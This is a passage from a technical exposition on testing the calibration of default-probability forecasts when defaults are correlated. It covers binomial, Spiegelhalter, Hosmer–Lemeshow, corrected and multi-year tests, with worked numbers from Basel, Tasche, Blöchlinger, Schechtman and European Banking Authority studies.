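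In this model, a forecast that includes the common factor x restores independence. With 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the default count has a variance of 50.5, of which 40.6 comes from year-to-year changes in the conditional PD and 9.9 from the borrowers' individual luck. If a forecaster knew x and announced p(x), only the variance from individual luck would remain. For x = −2, the forecast would be 2.69 percent, and the ordinary binomial test of that forecast would have the right size.

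X describes the whole year, however, so a forecaster in January knows at most part of it. If the forecaster's information explains half the variance of X, the borrowers still have an asset correlation of about 2.6 percent given that information. For 1,000 borrowers with a conditional PD of 1 percent, the variance inflation then falls from 5.1 to about 3, which is still enough to distort the test.

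### How often the binomial test rejects a correct forecast

In Tasche's example, 19 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted against a forecast of 1 percent, and an asset correlation of 5 percent raised the p-value from 0.7 to 11.1 percent. Most of the change comes from the variance, which the correlation inflates by a factor of 5.1. Dividing the z value of 2.86 by √5.1 gives 1.27, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10 percent.

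The 11.1 percent is calculated from the model. For each x, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution with probability p(x), and averaging these distributions over x gives the distribution of the count. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) calls this distribution the *correlated binomial*. The next table shows the same calculation for the ordinary binomial test at the 5 percent level, which rejects at 16 or more defaults. The last column gives the critical counts that the Basel Committee studies calculated for a test at the 1 percent level that accounts for the correlation.

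| Asset correlation | Outcome correlation | Variance inflation | Size by the normal formula | Size in the model | Critical count, 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 5% | 4.8% | 19 |
| 5% | 0.41% | 5.1 | 23% | 18% | 35 |
| 10% | 0.94% | 10.4 | 30% | 20% | 49 |
| 15% | 1.60% | 17.0 | 34% | 20% | 63 |
| 20% | 2.41% | 25.1 | 37% | 19% | 77 |

A bank with a correct PD of 1 percent would therefore fail the ordinary test in nearly one year out of five, even with the weakest correlation in the table. Stronger correlation hardly raises this rate, although the normal formula suggests that it should, because the distribution of default rates is skewed. With an asset correlation of 20 percent, the conditional PD is only 0.46 percent when x is 0, but it exceeds 5.5 percent in one year out of 44. Stronger correlation makes bad years worse but also less frequent, and the test result depends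 only on whether the default count reaches 16.

Because of the same skewness, the normal formula understates how many defaults can occur in a very bad year, even though it overstates the size of the ordinary 5 percent test. For an asset correlation of 20 percent, a normal distribution with the inflated variance would put the critical count for a 1 percent test at about 47 instead of 77.

Correlation matters less in small grades. For 100 borrowers with a PD of 1 percent, the Basel Committee's critical number of defaults rises only from 5 under independence to 6 with an asset correlation of 5 percent, and to 10 with 20 percent. For 10,000 borrowers, it rises from 125 to 322 and 755. Under independence, increasing the grade from 1,000 to 10,000 borrowers lowers the critical default rate from 1.9 to 1.25 percent, which makes the test much more precise. With an asset correlation of 20 percent,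 the rate falls only from 7.7 to about 7.6 percent, so the extra 9,000 borrowers add almost no precision.

In a very large grade, individual luck averages out and the default rate equals the conditional PD for the year. The one-sided binomial test then rejects whenever that conditional PD exceeds the forecast. For a PD of 1 percent, it rejects in 40 percent of years if the asset correlation is 5 percent, and in 29 percent of years if it is 20 percent. A two-sided test rejects every year, because the conditional PD almost never exactly equals the forecast.

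The lower rows of the table probably overstate the problem for most real loans. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considers an asset correlation of 5 percent appropriate for Germany and notes that the highest value in the Basel rules is 24 percent. Blöchlinger's *Validation of Default Probabilities* estimates a correlation of about 6.5 percent for companies rated by Standard & Poor's, based on annual default rates with a mean of 1.54 percent and a standard deviation of 1.05 percentage points.

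That paper also tests real forecasts. In 2001, 48 of 1,174 rated companies defaulted, while the forecasts based on their ratings implied 27. Under independence this is an excess of 4.1 standard deviations, but with an asset correlation of 6 percent the p-value is 22 percent. Blöchlinger also tested forecasts calculated from the companies' share prices and debts. The test of the average forecast rejected them in seven of the ten years from 2001 to 2010 under independence, and in none with a correlation of 6 percent. The forecasts' errors went in both directions, and over the decade the average forecast was 1.58 percent and the default rate 1.56 percent, so common shocks, rather than bad forecasts, plausibly explain most of the rejections.

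Casellina and colleagues found that allowing for correlation reduces the share of miscalibrated loans to small and medium-sized companies at European banks from 16.7 to about 3 percent.

### A confidence level mistaken for an error rate

The Basel Committee studies report a much higher rate. They plot the "true size of the type I error" of the binomial test at a nominal level of 0.1 percent and conclude that it is at least 80 percent for realistic PDs and grade sizes. If that were right, a bank with correct PDs would fail the test at least four times in five.

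The formula behind the plot is

Φ((√(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(p + 3.09√(p(1 − p)/n)) − Φ⁻¹(p))/√ρ).

The inner expression p + 3.09√(p(1 − p)/n) is the highest default rate that the test accepts under the normal approximation. For a large grade, the whole formula gives the probability that the default rate stays at or below this limit, and so the probability that a correct PD passes the test. The mistake probably arose because the studies use the letter q for a confidence level, such as 99.9 percent, and then describe the corresponding q under correlation as an error rate.

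For a PD of 1 percent, 1,000 borrowers and an asset correlation of 15 percent, the highest accepted default rate is 1.97 percent. The formula gives an 86.5 percent probability of staying within that limit, so the false-rejection rate is 13.5 percent. The exact test rejects at 22 or more defaults, and averaging the binomial distributions over x gives it a false-rejection rate of about 12 percent. Correct PDs are therefore rejected about 120 times as often as the nominal 0.1 percent level implies, though they still pass in most years.

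The studies' practical advice does not depend on the mistake. They suggest treating the binomial test as an early warning, so that a rejection leads to a closer look at the rating system but does not immediately affect its approval. That is sensible if about one correct PD in eight fails a test meant to reject one in a thousand.

### Correlation in the other two tests

Correlated outcomes affect the other tests in the same way, except that a weighted test multiplies the covariance of each pair of cases by both cases' weights.

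Suppose the 1,000 invented cases come in clusters of 20, such as patients on the same hospital ward, and everyone in a cluster has the same forecast. The outcome correlation is 5 percent within a cluster and zero between clusters. The variance inflation is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 in every group. Within a cluster all the weights are equal, so the same factor applies to all three tests. Dividing the two z values by √1.95 and H by 1.95 gives:

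| Test | Assuming independence | p-value | Allowing for clusters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled binomial | z = 2.62 | 0.9% | z = 1.88 | 6.0% |
| Spiegelhalter | z = 2.39 | 1.7% | z = 1.71 | 8.7% |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | H = 7.80 | 5.0% | H = 4.00 | 26% |

The z tests use two-sided p-values. Two clear rejections and a borderline result become three results that are not significant at the 5 percent level.

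Correlated outcomes affect the Hosmer–Lemeshow test more than the others. When the forecasts are correct and the variance is inflated by a factor of 1.95, a two-sided z test at the nominal 5 percent level rejects about 16 percent of the time, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejects about 26 percent of the time with three groups and about 50 percent with ten. Each group adds another inflated square to H, so as the number of groups increases, the excess of H over its expected value under independence grows faster than the spread of the chi-square distribution.

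Dividing H by a single number works here only because the inflation is the same in every group and no cluster contains cases from two groups. A recession that affects all of a bank's grades also makes their z values move together.

Blöchlinger's 2005 paper reports how the test performs in that situation. Blöchlinger simulated 10,000 loans in ten rating grades with an average PD of 3 percent, 10,000 times for each asset correlation. At a nominal level of 5 percent, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected correct PDs this often:

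| Asset correlation | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct PDs rejected | 6.5% | 74.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

The size of the grades explains the jump at 5 percent. One grade had 2,460 loans and a PD of 3.2 percent, which gives an outcome correlation of 0.9 percent and a variance inflation of about 23. That grade alone adds about 23 to H on average, which exceeds the cut-off of 18.3 for all ten grades together.

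The simulation also included PDs that were too low, averaging 2.5 instead of 3 percent. With an asset correlation of 5 percent, the test rejected these PDs 77 percent of the time, hardly more often than the correct ones. With a correlation of 15 percent, it rejected them slightly less often than the correct ones, so a rejection provided no evidence that the PDs were too low.

*Validation of Default Probabilities* extends the comparison to the Spiegelhalter test. In simulations of five years with 1,000 loans per year, an average default probability of 2 percent and an asset correlation of 20 percent, the Spiegelhalter and Pearson chi-square tests both rejected correct forecasts about 75 percent of the time at the nominal 5 percent level. The similarity is unsurprising because the Spiegelhalter weights for loans are all close to 1 and a common factor adds up across borrowers much as it does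 in the pooled test.

### When a common factor cancels out

The Spiegelhalter test can behave very differently when forecasts lie on both sides of 50 percent. If a forecaster gives a party a 20 percent chance of winning in each of 500 districts and an 80 percent chance in each of another 500, a late national swing towards the party produces extra wins in both groups. These wins worsen the Brier score in the first group and improve it in the second.

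Suppose every pair of districts has a positive outcome correlation of δ. For the pooled test, this multiplies the variance by the usual 1 + 999δ. The Spiegelhalter test gives the two groups weights of 0.6 and −0.6, so correlation within a group raises the variance and correlation across groups lowers it. There are slightly more pairs across groups than within them, so the variance is multiplied by 1 − δ. If δ is 1 percent, the variance is about 11 times its value under independence for the pooled test and 1 percent below it for the Spiegelhalter test.

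The cancellation is less complete in the one-factor model because a swing moves the two groups by different amounts. With an asset correlation of 5 percent, a swing against the party that lowers its chances from 80 to 66 percent in one group lowers them from 20 to 9 percent in the other. At this correlation and a nominal 5 percent level, the pooled test rejects correct forecasts about 70 percent of the time and the Spiegelhalter test about 9 percent. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test with two groups, which responds to both kinds of error, rejects them about two thirds of the time.

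The Spiegelhalter test is robust to the swing for the same reason that it misses forecasts that are all too low by the same amount. It is not robust to every common influence. If a campaign full of surprises makes upsets more likely everywhere, the extra wins among underdogs and the extra losses among favorites cancel out in the pooled test but add up in the Spiegelhalter test.

### Outcomes that exclude one another

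Outcomes can also be negatively correlated, and then a test rejects too rarely. This happens in a contest with one winner. Suppose five horses run in a race and the forecasts are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The forecasts and the outcomes each add up to 1, so the sum of Yᵢ − pᵢ is zero whichever horse wins. After 100 such races, the pooled test has 500 cases and a z value of exactly 0. The test can never reject forecasts that add up to 1 in each race, however wrong they are, even if the forecaster listed the chances in reverse order and gave the best horse 5 percent.

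Two horses in the same race cannot both win, so the covariance of their outcomes is −pᵢpⱼ. These covariances exactly cancel the variances of the single outcomes, so the total number of wins has zero variance, whereas the pooled test assumes a variance of 71.5 for the 100 races.

If m horses in a race have equal chances, the correlation between the outcomes of any two is −1/(m − 1), which makes the variance inflation 1 + (m − 1)δ equal to zero. The horses cannot all share a more negative correlation, because the variance would then be negative. A large number of cases can therefore share only a very small negative correlation, while a positive one can be as high as 1. A common factor cannot produce negative correlation between cases with the same conditional probability, because their covariance is the variance of that probability, which cannot be negative.

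The Spiegelhalter test can reject forecasts for a race because its weights differ from horse to horse, but it does so too rarely. For these five forecasts, the true variance of its weighted sum is 0.057 per race instead of the assumed 0.202. At the nominal 5 percent level, the test rejects correct forecasts well under 0.1 percent of the time.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test does much better if each of the five forecast values has its own group. Each group then contains one horse from every race, and races are independent, so each count has the variance the test assumes. The negative correlation between groups raises the size only to about 7 percent, and with enough races the test would reject the reversed forecasts. But if all five horses had a forecast of 20 percent, they would be in the same group and H would always be zero. A tester can avoid this by choosing one horse from each race before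 the start, for example by drawing lots, and applying the ordinary binomial test to those horses alone.

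## Tests with the correlation built in, and their loss of power

A tester can bring a test's size back to its nominal level by assuming a value for the correlation between outcomes. For the binomial test, the tester still counts the events but compares the count with a wider distribution.

### A higher critical count

This wider distribution is the correlated binomial, the average of the binomial distributions for all states of the economy, x. The probability of k or more defaults is

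P(D ≥ k) = ∫ P(D ≥ k | x) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. The corrected critical count is the smallest k for which this probability is at most the nominal level.

For 1,000 borrowers with a 1 percent probability of default and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the probability of 24 or more defaults is just above 5 percent, and that of 25 or more is 4.3 percent. At the 5 percent level, the corrected test therefore rejects at 25 or more defaults, compared with 16 or more for the test that assumes independence.

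A computer can evaluate the integral directly. Tasche's 2003 paper also gives two approximations that work in a spreadsheet. One takes the default rate of an infinitely large grade and adds a correction for the grade's actual size. The other replaces the distribution of the default rate with a Beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a PD of 1 percent and a 5 percent level, these are the highest default counts that the test accepts:

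| Borrowers | Independent | Asset correlation 5%: size correction | Asset correlation 5%: Beta | Asset correlation 20%: size correction | Asset correlation 20%: Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 250 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 24 | 25 | 39 | 42 |

The approximations diverge at the 0.1 percent level. With 1,000 borrowers and an asset correlation of 20 percent, they give limits of 148 and 118 defaults. Tasche trusts the size correction more at this level because it approximates the tail of the distribution, while the Beta method approximates the center.

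### The ceiling on power

The higher critical count makes wrong forecasts harder to detect. Suppose the true PD is 2 percent, twice the forecast. If defaults were independent, the rule of 16 defaults would detect this about 85 percent of the time. With an asset correlation of 5 percent, the same rule detects it 58 percent of the time, and the corrected rule of 25 defaults 28 percent.

More loans hardly help. The corrected test detects the doubled PD about 33 percent of the time with 10,000 borrowers, and about 34 percent with any larger number. The reason is easiest to see on a transformed scale. In a very large grade, the default rate equals the conditional PD, so

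Φ⁻¹(default rate) = (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ x)/√(1 − ρ).

On this scale the default rate is normally distributed around a point that depends on the PD, with a standard deviation of √ρ/√(1 − ρ). That spread comes entirely from the state of the economy, and it does not shrink as the grade grows. If p is the forecast and q the true PD, the highest power that a one-sided test at the 5 percent level can reach with one year of data is

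Φ((Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p))/√ρ − 1.645).

For a forecast of 1 percent, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Asset correlation | Highest accepted default rate | True PD 2% | True PD 3% | True PD 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 34% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 22% | 41% | 70% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 15% | 26% | 45% |

With an asset correlation of 20 percent, a bank could understate its risk by a factor of five and still pass the test more than half the time. Blöchlinger quotes the Basel Committee studies as concluding that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration are currently available". The formula shows that no test based only on the default count for a single grade in a single year can be really powerful.

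### Testing level and shape separately

A bank with several grades can use more than one count. The Basel Committee studies listed further tests of several grades at once among the open questions, to supplement the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which assumes independence.

One answer is to separate the level of the forecasts, whose calibration a recession disturbs, from their shape, whose calibration it mostly leaves alone. Blöchlinger's 2005 paper does this, and Blöchlinger and Markus Leippold published a developed version for a single year in 2011. Forecasts have the right level if their average equals the true average, and the right shape if the ratios between them are right. If a bank forecasts 1 and 2 percent for two equal groups whose true PDs are 2 and 4 percent, the shape is right and the level is wrong. Forecasts are calibrated if and only if both their level and their shape are right.

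Blöchlinger's *Validation of Default Probabilities* bases the shape test on which borrowers default. Suppose half the borrowers have a PD of 1 percent and half 5 percent. If the forecasts are right, one sixth of the defaulters should come from the safer half. The statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen borrower, with ties counting half. Here it should be 66.7 percent, which follows from the forecasts alone. A recession that doubles both default rates does not change either figure.

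The 2005 version compared defaulters with non-defaulters. That comparison shifts slightly with the economy, because a bad year removes more risky borrowers than safe ones from the non-defaulters. Comparing defaulters with all borrowers avoids this.

The level test does need a correlation. It uses F, the distribution of the average default rate under the assumed common shock, to convert the observed rate into a standard normal value, Φ⁻¹(F(observed rate)). The level and shape statistics are independent in large samples, so the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

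Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers in each half and 60 default instead of the expected 30. With an asset correlation of 6 percent, a one-sided test of the level does not reject the forecasts at 5 percent significance. If 10 of the 60 defaults come from the safer half, the shape matches the forecasts exactly, and a bad year explains the result. If 20 come from the safer half, the shape statistic is about −3.5, and a bad year no longer explains the result well.

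How good this explanation is depends on whether a recession raises every PD by the same factor. Blöchlinger assumes that it does on average, but in the one-factor model a bad year raises low PDs by a larger factor. With an asset correlation of 5 percent and x = −2, a PD of 1 percent rises to 2.7 percent and a PD of 5 percent to 11.0 percent. In a portfolio split equally between these two PDs, the safer half then supplies 20 percent of the defaulters instead of 17. With 600 defaults, that difference is about two standard errors, so in a large portfolio the shape test can reject correct forecasts in a severe recession.

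*Validation of Default Probabilities* reports simulations that follow its own assumption. With five years of data and asset correlations from 0 to 20 percent, the level, shape and combined tests all had about the right size, but correlation reduced the combined test's power. Blöchlinger tried the combined test on 1,000 loans a year, with forecasts that had the wrong shape and averaged 1.5 percent when the true average was 2 percent. After twenty years, the test almost always detected the error if the loans were independent, but missed it more than half the time if the asset correlation was 20 percent.

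### Reversing the null hypothesis

When a test has little power, a bank that understates its PDs will often pass. One can also test the opposite null hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof on the bank, when defaults are correlated. *Joint Validation of Credit Rating PDs under Default Correlation* (Schechtman, 2007), a working paper of Brazil's central bank, does this for several grades at once. Its null hypothesis is that at least one grade has a true PD at or above some limit, and rejecting it validates the rating system. The test therefore controls the probability of accepting a bad system.

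The limit u for each grade has to be above the forecast, since no amount of data could prove that a PD lies below its own true value. The test averages Φ⁻¹(default rate) over Y years, which it treats as independent, and validates the system if in every grade this average is at most

(Φ⁻¹(u) − z√(ρ/Y))/√(1 − ρ),

where z is 1.645 for a 5 percent level. Every grade has to pass, so the tester needs no Bonferroni correction. If one grade's PD is at or above its limit, the chance that the whole system passes cannot exceed the chance that this grade does.

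Schechtman calculated how far above the forecast the limit must be for a grade with a correct forecast to have an 80 percent chance of passing. With five years of data, an asset correlation of 15 percent and a significance level of 15 percent, the limit must be about 2 percent for a forecast of 1 percent, 9 percent for a forecast of 5 percent and 17 percent for a forecast of 10 percent. The test can therefore show that a PD is less than about twice its forecast, but hardly anything more precise.

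With several grades, the chance that a correct system passes is lower. Schechtman set each grade's limit at the PD of the next riskier grade, the most generous choice considered, and took the correlation between grades to be 80 percent of that within a grade. At a 15 percent level, correct systems with four grades passed this often:

| PDs of the four grades | Ten years, asset correlation 12% | Five years, asset correlation 18% |
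|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 95% | 65% |
| 2%, 9.5%, 17%, 24.5% | 82% | 49% |

The evenly spaced grades do worse because the riskiest grade's forecast, 24.5 percent, and its limit, 32 percent, are close together on the Φ⁻¹ scale. When Schechtman put the limits halfway between neighbouring grades, a comparable system with PDs in a geometric progression had only a 37 percent chance of passing in the least favourable setting.

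Reversing the null hypothesis does not add information. Suppose a very large grade has a forecast of 1 percent, an asset correlation of 5 percent and a limit of 2 percent. With one year of data and a 5 percent level, the reversed test validates the forecast only if the default rate is at most 0.65 percent. A correct forecast passes 34 percent of the time, which is also the ceiling on the ordinary test's power. Neither test rejects its null hypothesis when the default rate is between 0.65 and 2.2 percent, which happens in about six years out of ten if the forecast is correct.

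The formula also assumes that each grade has very many borrowers. In Schechtman's simulation of five years with 100 borrowers, a PD of 3 percent and an asset correlation of 20 percent, a test with a nominal level of 10 percent had a size of only about 4 percent, so it was even harder to pass than the theory implies.

### Blümke's tests for one year and for many

Blümke's *Probability of default validation* builds the one-factor model into two tests that keep the usual null hypothesis. The first is a score test that uses a single year of data and checks the PDs of all grades at once. It measures how steeply the probability of the observed defaults changes as the PDs move away from the forecasts. This slope should be close to zero if the forecasts are right. In Blümke's simulations, the test's size matched its nominal level.

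The second test uses several years of data on one grade. It rejects the PD if the second-highest yearly default rate exceeds a limit, so one exceptional year cannot cause a rejection. For a PD of 1 percent, eight years and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the limit is 2.27 percent. If the PD is correct, the default rate of a very large grade exceeds this limit in about 4.6 percent of years, and the probability that it does so in at least two of eight independent years is 5 percent. With fifteen years, two such years are more likely, so the limit rises to 2.66 percent.

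The additional years make the test much more powerful. If the true PD is 2 percent, the default rate has a 32 percent chance of exceeding the 2.27 percent limit in each year, and the test rejects the forecast about 79 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for one year of data.

That calculation assumes the years are independent. Casellina and colleagues simulated five million series of default rates for each setting. With independent years, this order test rejected correct PDs between 5.1 and 5.3 percent of the time. With a serial correlation of 40 percent in the common factor, it rejected them 11 to 12 percent of the time. When the simulated defaults were independent of one another, so that the assumed asset correlation of 5 percent was too high, the test never rejected a correct PD.

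### The European Banking Authority study

The staff paper by Casellina and colleagues applies a corrected binomial test to European banks. Its model adds persistence to the one-factor model. The common factor in year t is

yₜ = ψyₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where ψ is the serial correlation and eₜ is a new standard normal shock. A bad year therefore tends to follow a bad year. The critical count comes from the same averaging over states as before, but with the distribution of this new factor.

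To check the test, they simulated correct forecasts a million times for each combination of portfolio size, PD and correlation. At a 5 percent level and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the tests rejected this often:

| Borrowers | PD | Serial correlation | Uncorrected | Corrected for asset correlation | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 0% | 10.3% | 4.1% | – |
| 500 | 5% | 0% | 21.9% | 4.8% | – |
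| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 27.5% | 5.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0% | 36.8% | 5.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 36.7% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 34.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% |

The Jeffreys test gave the same rates as the uncorrected binomial test to the first decimal place in every setting. The fully corrected test had the right size throughout, as expected, because it used the true correlations from the simulation.

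The rate of 11.9 percent looks like a separate effect of persistence, but it comes from a choice in the model. The shocks eₜ always have a variance of 1, so the factor has a variance of 1/(1 − ψ²), which is 2.8 when ψ is 80 percent. A more variable factor makes borrowers move together more strongly within each year. The asset correlation that applies to any one year is then

ρ/(1 − ψ²(1 − ρ)),

which is 12.8 percent when ρ is 5 percent and ψ is 80 percent. A test that corrects for 5 percent when the real figure is 12.8 percent rejects 11.9 percent of correct forecasts in a very large grade, exactly the simulated rate. Casellina and colleagues point out that Blümke's later models keep the factor's variance at 1. In that version, serial correlation leaves the distribution of a single year's default rate unchanged, so a one-year test needs no extra correction for it. They do not claim that their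 version is more realistic. They chose it to show how far the right tail of the default rate can stretch.

The data cover loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 banks from 2017 to 2024. Weighted by loan size, the average PD was between 1.2 and 1.9 times the default rate in every year. The uncorrected test nevertheless rejected 301 of the 2,250 yearly grade results, and those grades held 16.7 percent of the lending. That share ranged from 10.0 percent in 2021 to 26.0 percent in 2018.

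A single grade could change these figures a lot. One grade, with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of loans, had a PD of 1.54 percent and a default rate of 1.75 percent, and narrowly failed. If its PD had been 0.036 percentage points higher, it would have passed, and the share for 2023 would have been 13.5 percent instead of 17.2 percent.

Casellina and colleagues then repeated the exercise with fifteen combinations of asset and serial correlation. The third column here applies the formula above to eight cases:

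| Asset correlation | Serial correlation | Asset correlation within one year | Grade results rejected | Share of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 301 | 16.7% |
| 1% | 40% | 1.2% | 240 | 11.1% |
| 3% | 40% | 3.6% | 159 | 6.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 5.9% | 127 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 7.6% | 109 | 4.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 11.7% | 85 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 12.8% | 83 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 23.6% | 64 | 2.9% |

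The results follow the third column closely. An asset correlation of 10 percent with mild persistence gives almost the same results as 5 percent with strong persistence, because both imply a correlation of about 12 percent within a year.

The paper's main estimate, that 2.9 to 3.5 percent of lending is flagged, assumes a serial correlation of 80 percent, a value taken from earlier research. The banks' own data suggest about 40 percent, though eight years are too few for a reliable estimate. With 40 percent and an asset correlation between 5 and 10 percent, the flagged share is 3.5 to 5.5 percent, still far below 16.7 percent. Even an asset correlation of 1 percent reduces flagged lending by a third. The conclusion that the uncorrected test exaggerates the problem is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3 percent.

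The study also estimates how correcting the errors would affect bank capital. If banks raised each failing PD just enough to pass, their overall Tier 1 capital ratio (highest-quality capital relative to risk-weighted assets) would fall by 0.103 percentage points under the uncorrected test and by 0.038 points under the corrected test with correlations of 5 and 80 percent. Both effects are small relative to the average ratio of 15.7 percent, but the largest effect on one bank in one year, under the uncorrected test, exceeded 3 percentage points.

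A low flagged share does not show that the other PDs are right. The simulations cover only correct forecasts, so they measure the corrected test's size but not its power. Under the ceiling formula, with an asset correlation of 12.8 percent within a year, the test has at most a 19 percent chance of detecting that the true PD is 2 percent when the forecast is 1 percent. In 2024, the corrected test with correlations of 5 and 80 percent flagged no lending. The order test, which used all eight years but assumed they were independent, flagged 16.1 percent of lending.

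### Which correlation to assume

Every corrected test except the shape test needs a value for the asset correlation, and a wrong value brings the size problem back. Suppose a tester assumes a correlation of 5 percent for a very large grade with a PD of 1 percent. If the true correlation is 10 percent, the test rejects correct forecasts 9 percent of the time. If it is 2 percent, the test rejects them less than 1 percent of the time and loses power unnecessarily.

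The correlation is usually estimated from how much default rates vary between years. Blöchlinger's estimate of 6.5 percent for companies rated by Standard & Poor's is based on a standard deviation of 1.05 percentage points, and a standard deviation of 1.54 points would give about 12 percent. Even with ten independent years of data, the standard error of the standard deviation is roughly a quarter of its value, so one standard error on either side gives correlations from about 4 to 9 percent. Persistence in default rates from year to year widens this range.

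Schechtman takes the correlations from the Basel capital formula, 12 to 24 percent for corporate loans, instead of estimating them. Regulators chose these values for setting capital, where a higher correlation is cautious because it raises the requirement. In an ordinary calibration test, a higher correlation is less cautious because an understated PD passes more easily. In Schechtman's reversed test, a higher correlation makes validation harder, so the Basel values remain cautious.

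These difficulties are one reason to keep the uncorrected test as an early warning, as the Basel Committee studies suggested. Casellina and colleagues likewise consider rejecting too many PDs safer than rejecting too few, but they note that false alarms can lead banks to recalibrate sound models, which makes the models less stable and takes up supervisors' time.

The uncorrected and corrected tests use the same default count, so the choice between them is a choice of cut-off. For 1,000 borrowers, a forecast of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the options include:

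| Reject at | Correct forecast rejected | True PD of 2% detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 defaults | 18% | 58% |
| 19 defaults | 11% | 46% |
| 25 defaults | 4% | 28% |

If one grade in ten has a true PD twice its forecast and the other forecasts are right, about a quarter of the grades that fail at a cut-off of 16 defaults have wrong forecasts, compared with about four in ten at a cut-off of 25. The lower cut-off makes sense if a failure only prompts someone to examine the grade, and the higher one if a failure raises the bank's capital requirement. Neither is a good basis for an automatic penalty, because most of the grades that fail would have correct forecasts.

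A tester can also report the lowest correlation at which the forecast passes, instead of fixing one correlation. For example, a very large grade with a PD of 1 percent and a default rate of 2.4 percent fails the 5 percent test at any asset correlation below about 6.3 percent. That is in the middle of the range from 4 to 9 percent, so the evidence on correlation is too weak to determine whether this grade passes.

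## Tests that rely on independent years or clusters

A tester with several years of data can test forecasts without assuming a value for the correlation between outcomes. Outcomes within a year may depend on one another in any way, provided that the years are independent, because the test estimates chance variation from the spread of the yearly results. The same approach works for other independent clusters, such as patients grouped by hospital. Its power depends mainly on the number of clusters, not the number of cases.

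### The normal test on yearly default rates

Tasche describes the simplest version in the 2006 paper. Take a rating grade with the same PD forecast, p, in each of T years. If dₜ is the default rate in year t and d̄ is the average of these rates, the test estimates the variance between years as

σ̂² = Σ(dₜ − d̄)²/(T − 1)

and compares z = (d̄ − p)/(σ̂/√T) with the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the forecast is 2 percent and the default rates in five years are 1.4, 2.9, 2.2, 3.6 and 1.9 percent. They average 2.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.86 points and a standard error of 0.386, so z is 0.4/0.386 = 1.04 and the test does not reject. With 5,000 borrowers a year, a pooled binomial test would treat the data as 25,000 independent cases and give a z of 4.5.

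Tasche simulated the test for a forecast of 2 percent and five years of data:

| True PD | Rejected at the 1% level | Rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.60% |
| 2.0% (forecast correct) | 2.05% | 7.96% |
| 2.5% | 19.6% | 30.1% |
| 5.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The size is about twice the nominal level in the first column and slightly too low in the second. Five years give only a rough estimate of σ, so if default rates followed a normal distribution, the normal cut-offs would reject about 4 percent of correct forecasts at the 1 percent level and 13 percent at the 10 percent level. Tasche's figures are lower, probably because default rates have a long upper tail. One very bad year raises the average, but it also raises the estimated standard deviation, which limits z. Student's t distribution, which allows for the rough estimate of σ, would raise the 1 percent cut-off from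 2.33 to 3.75 and reduce the power further.

Adding years helps much more than adding borrowers. For a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the default rate of an infinitely large grade in a single year has a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points. The average default rate over ten years with 100 borrowers a year has a standard error of only 0.37 points, so 1,000 loans spread over ten years are more informative than a million loans in one year.

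The Basel Committee studies extend the test to forecasts that change from year to year by replacing each default rate with its gap from that year's forecast. They describe estimating the variance from the squared gaps alone, but favor subtracting the average gap first, because otherwise a wrong forecast inflates the estimated variance. This matters when there are few years. With five years, z can never exceed 2 without the subtraction, so the test could not reject any forecast at the 1 percent level, even if the default rate were ten times the forecast every year.

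### The traffic-lights test

The traffic-lights test assigns each year a color based on its ordinary binomial z value. A year is green if z is zero or less, yellow up to 0.84, orange up to 1.64 and red above that. If the forecast is right and the defaults are independent, the four colors have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. Tasche's 2003 paper uses a similar name for a method that needs an assumed asset correlation.

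The test then calculates

V = 1000 × green + 100 × yellow + 10 × orange + red,

where each word stands for the number of years of that color, and rejects the forecasts if V is too low. With fewer than ten years, V ranks the results first by the number of green years, then by the number of yellow ones, and so on. For five years and a 5 percent level, the rule rejects if no year is green, or if one is green and at most one is yellow. Under independence this happens 5.9 percent of the time.

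Unlike the normal test, this test assumes independence within each year, because the z values that determine the colors use the binomial standard deviation. It is less sensitive to correlation than the binomial test because its result depends mostly on the number of green years, and correlation changes the chance of a green year only moderately. In a very large grade with a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 5 percent, that chance is 60 percent instead of 50. The chance of a red year rises much more, from 5 to nearly 40 percent, but a red year has little effect on the result unless there are few green years.

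Blochwitz, Hohl and colleagues (2004), in *Validating Default Probabilities on Short Time Series*, compared the two tests by simulation, and the Basel Committee studies reprinted the results. Each of the 25,000 runs per scenario covered five years with 1,000 borrowers a year. In the correlated scenarios below, the asset correlation rose from 5 to 9 percent over the five years and the common factor had a serial correlation of 20 percent. To measure power, they set the true PDs 0.05 percentage points above the low forecasts and 0.5 points above the high ones. At the 5 percent level, the tests rejected this often:

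| Defaults | Yearly forecasts | Correct forecasts: normal | Correct forecasts: traffic lights | Wrong forecasts: normal | Wrong forecasts: traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
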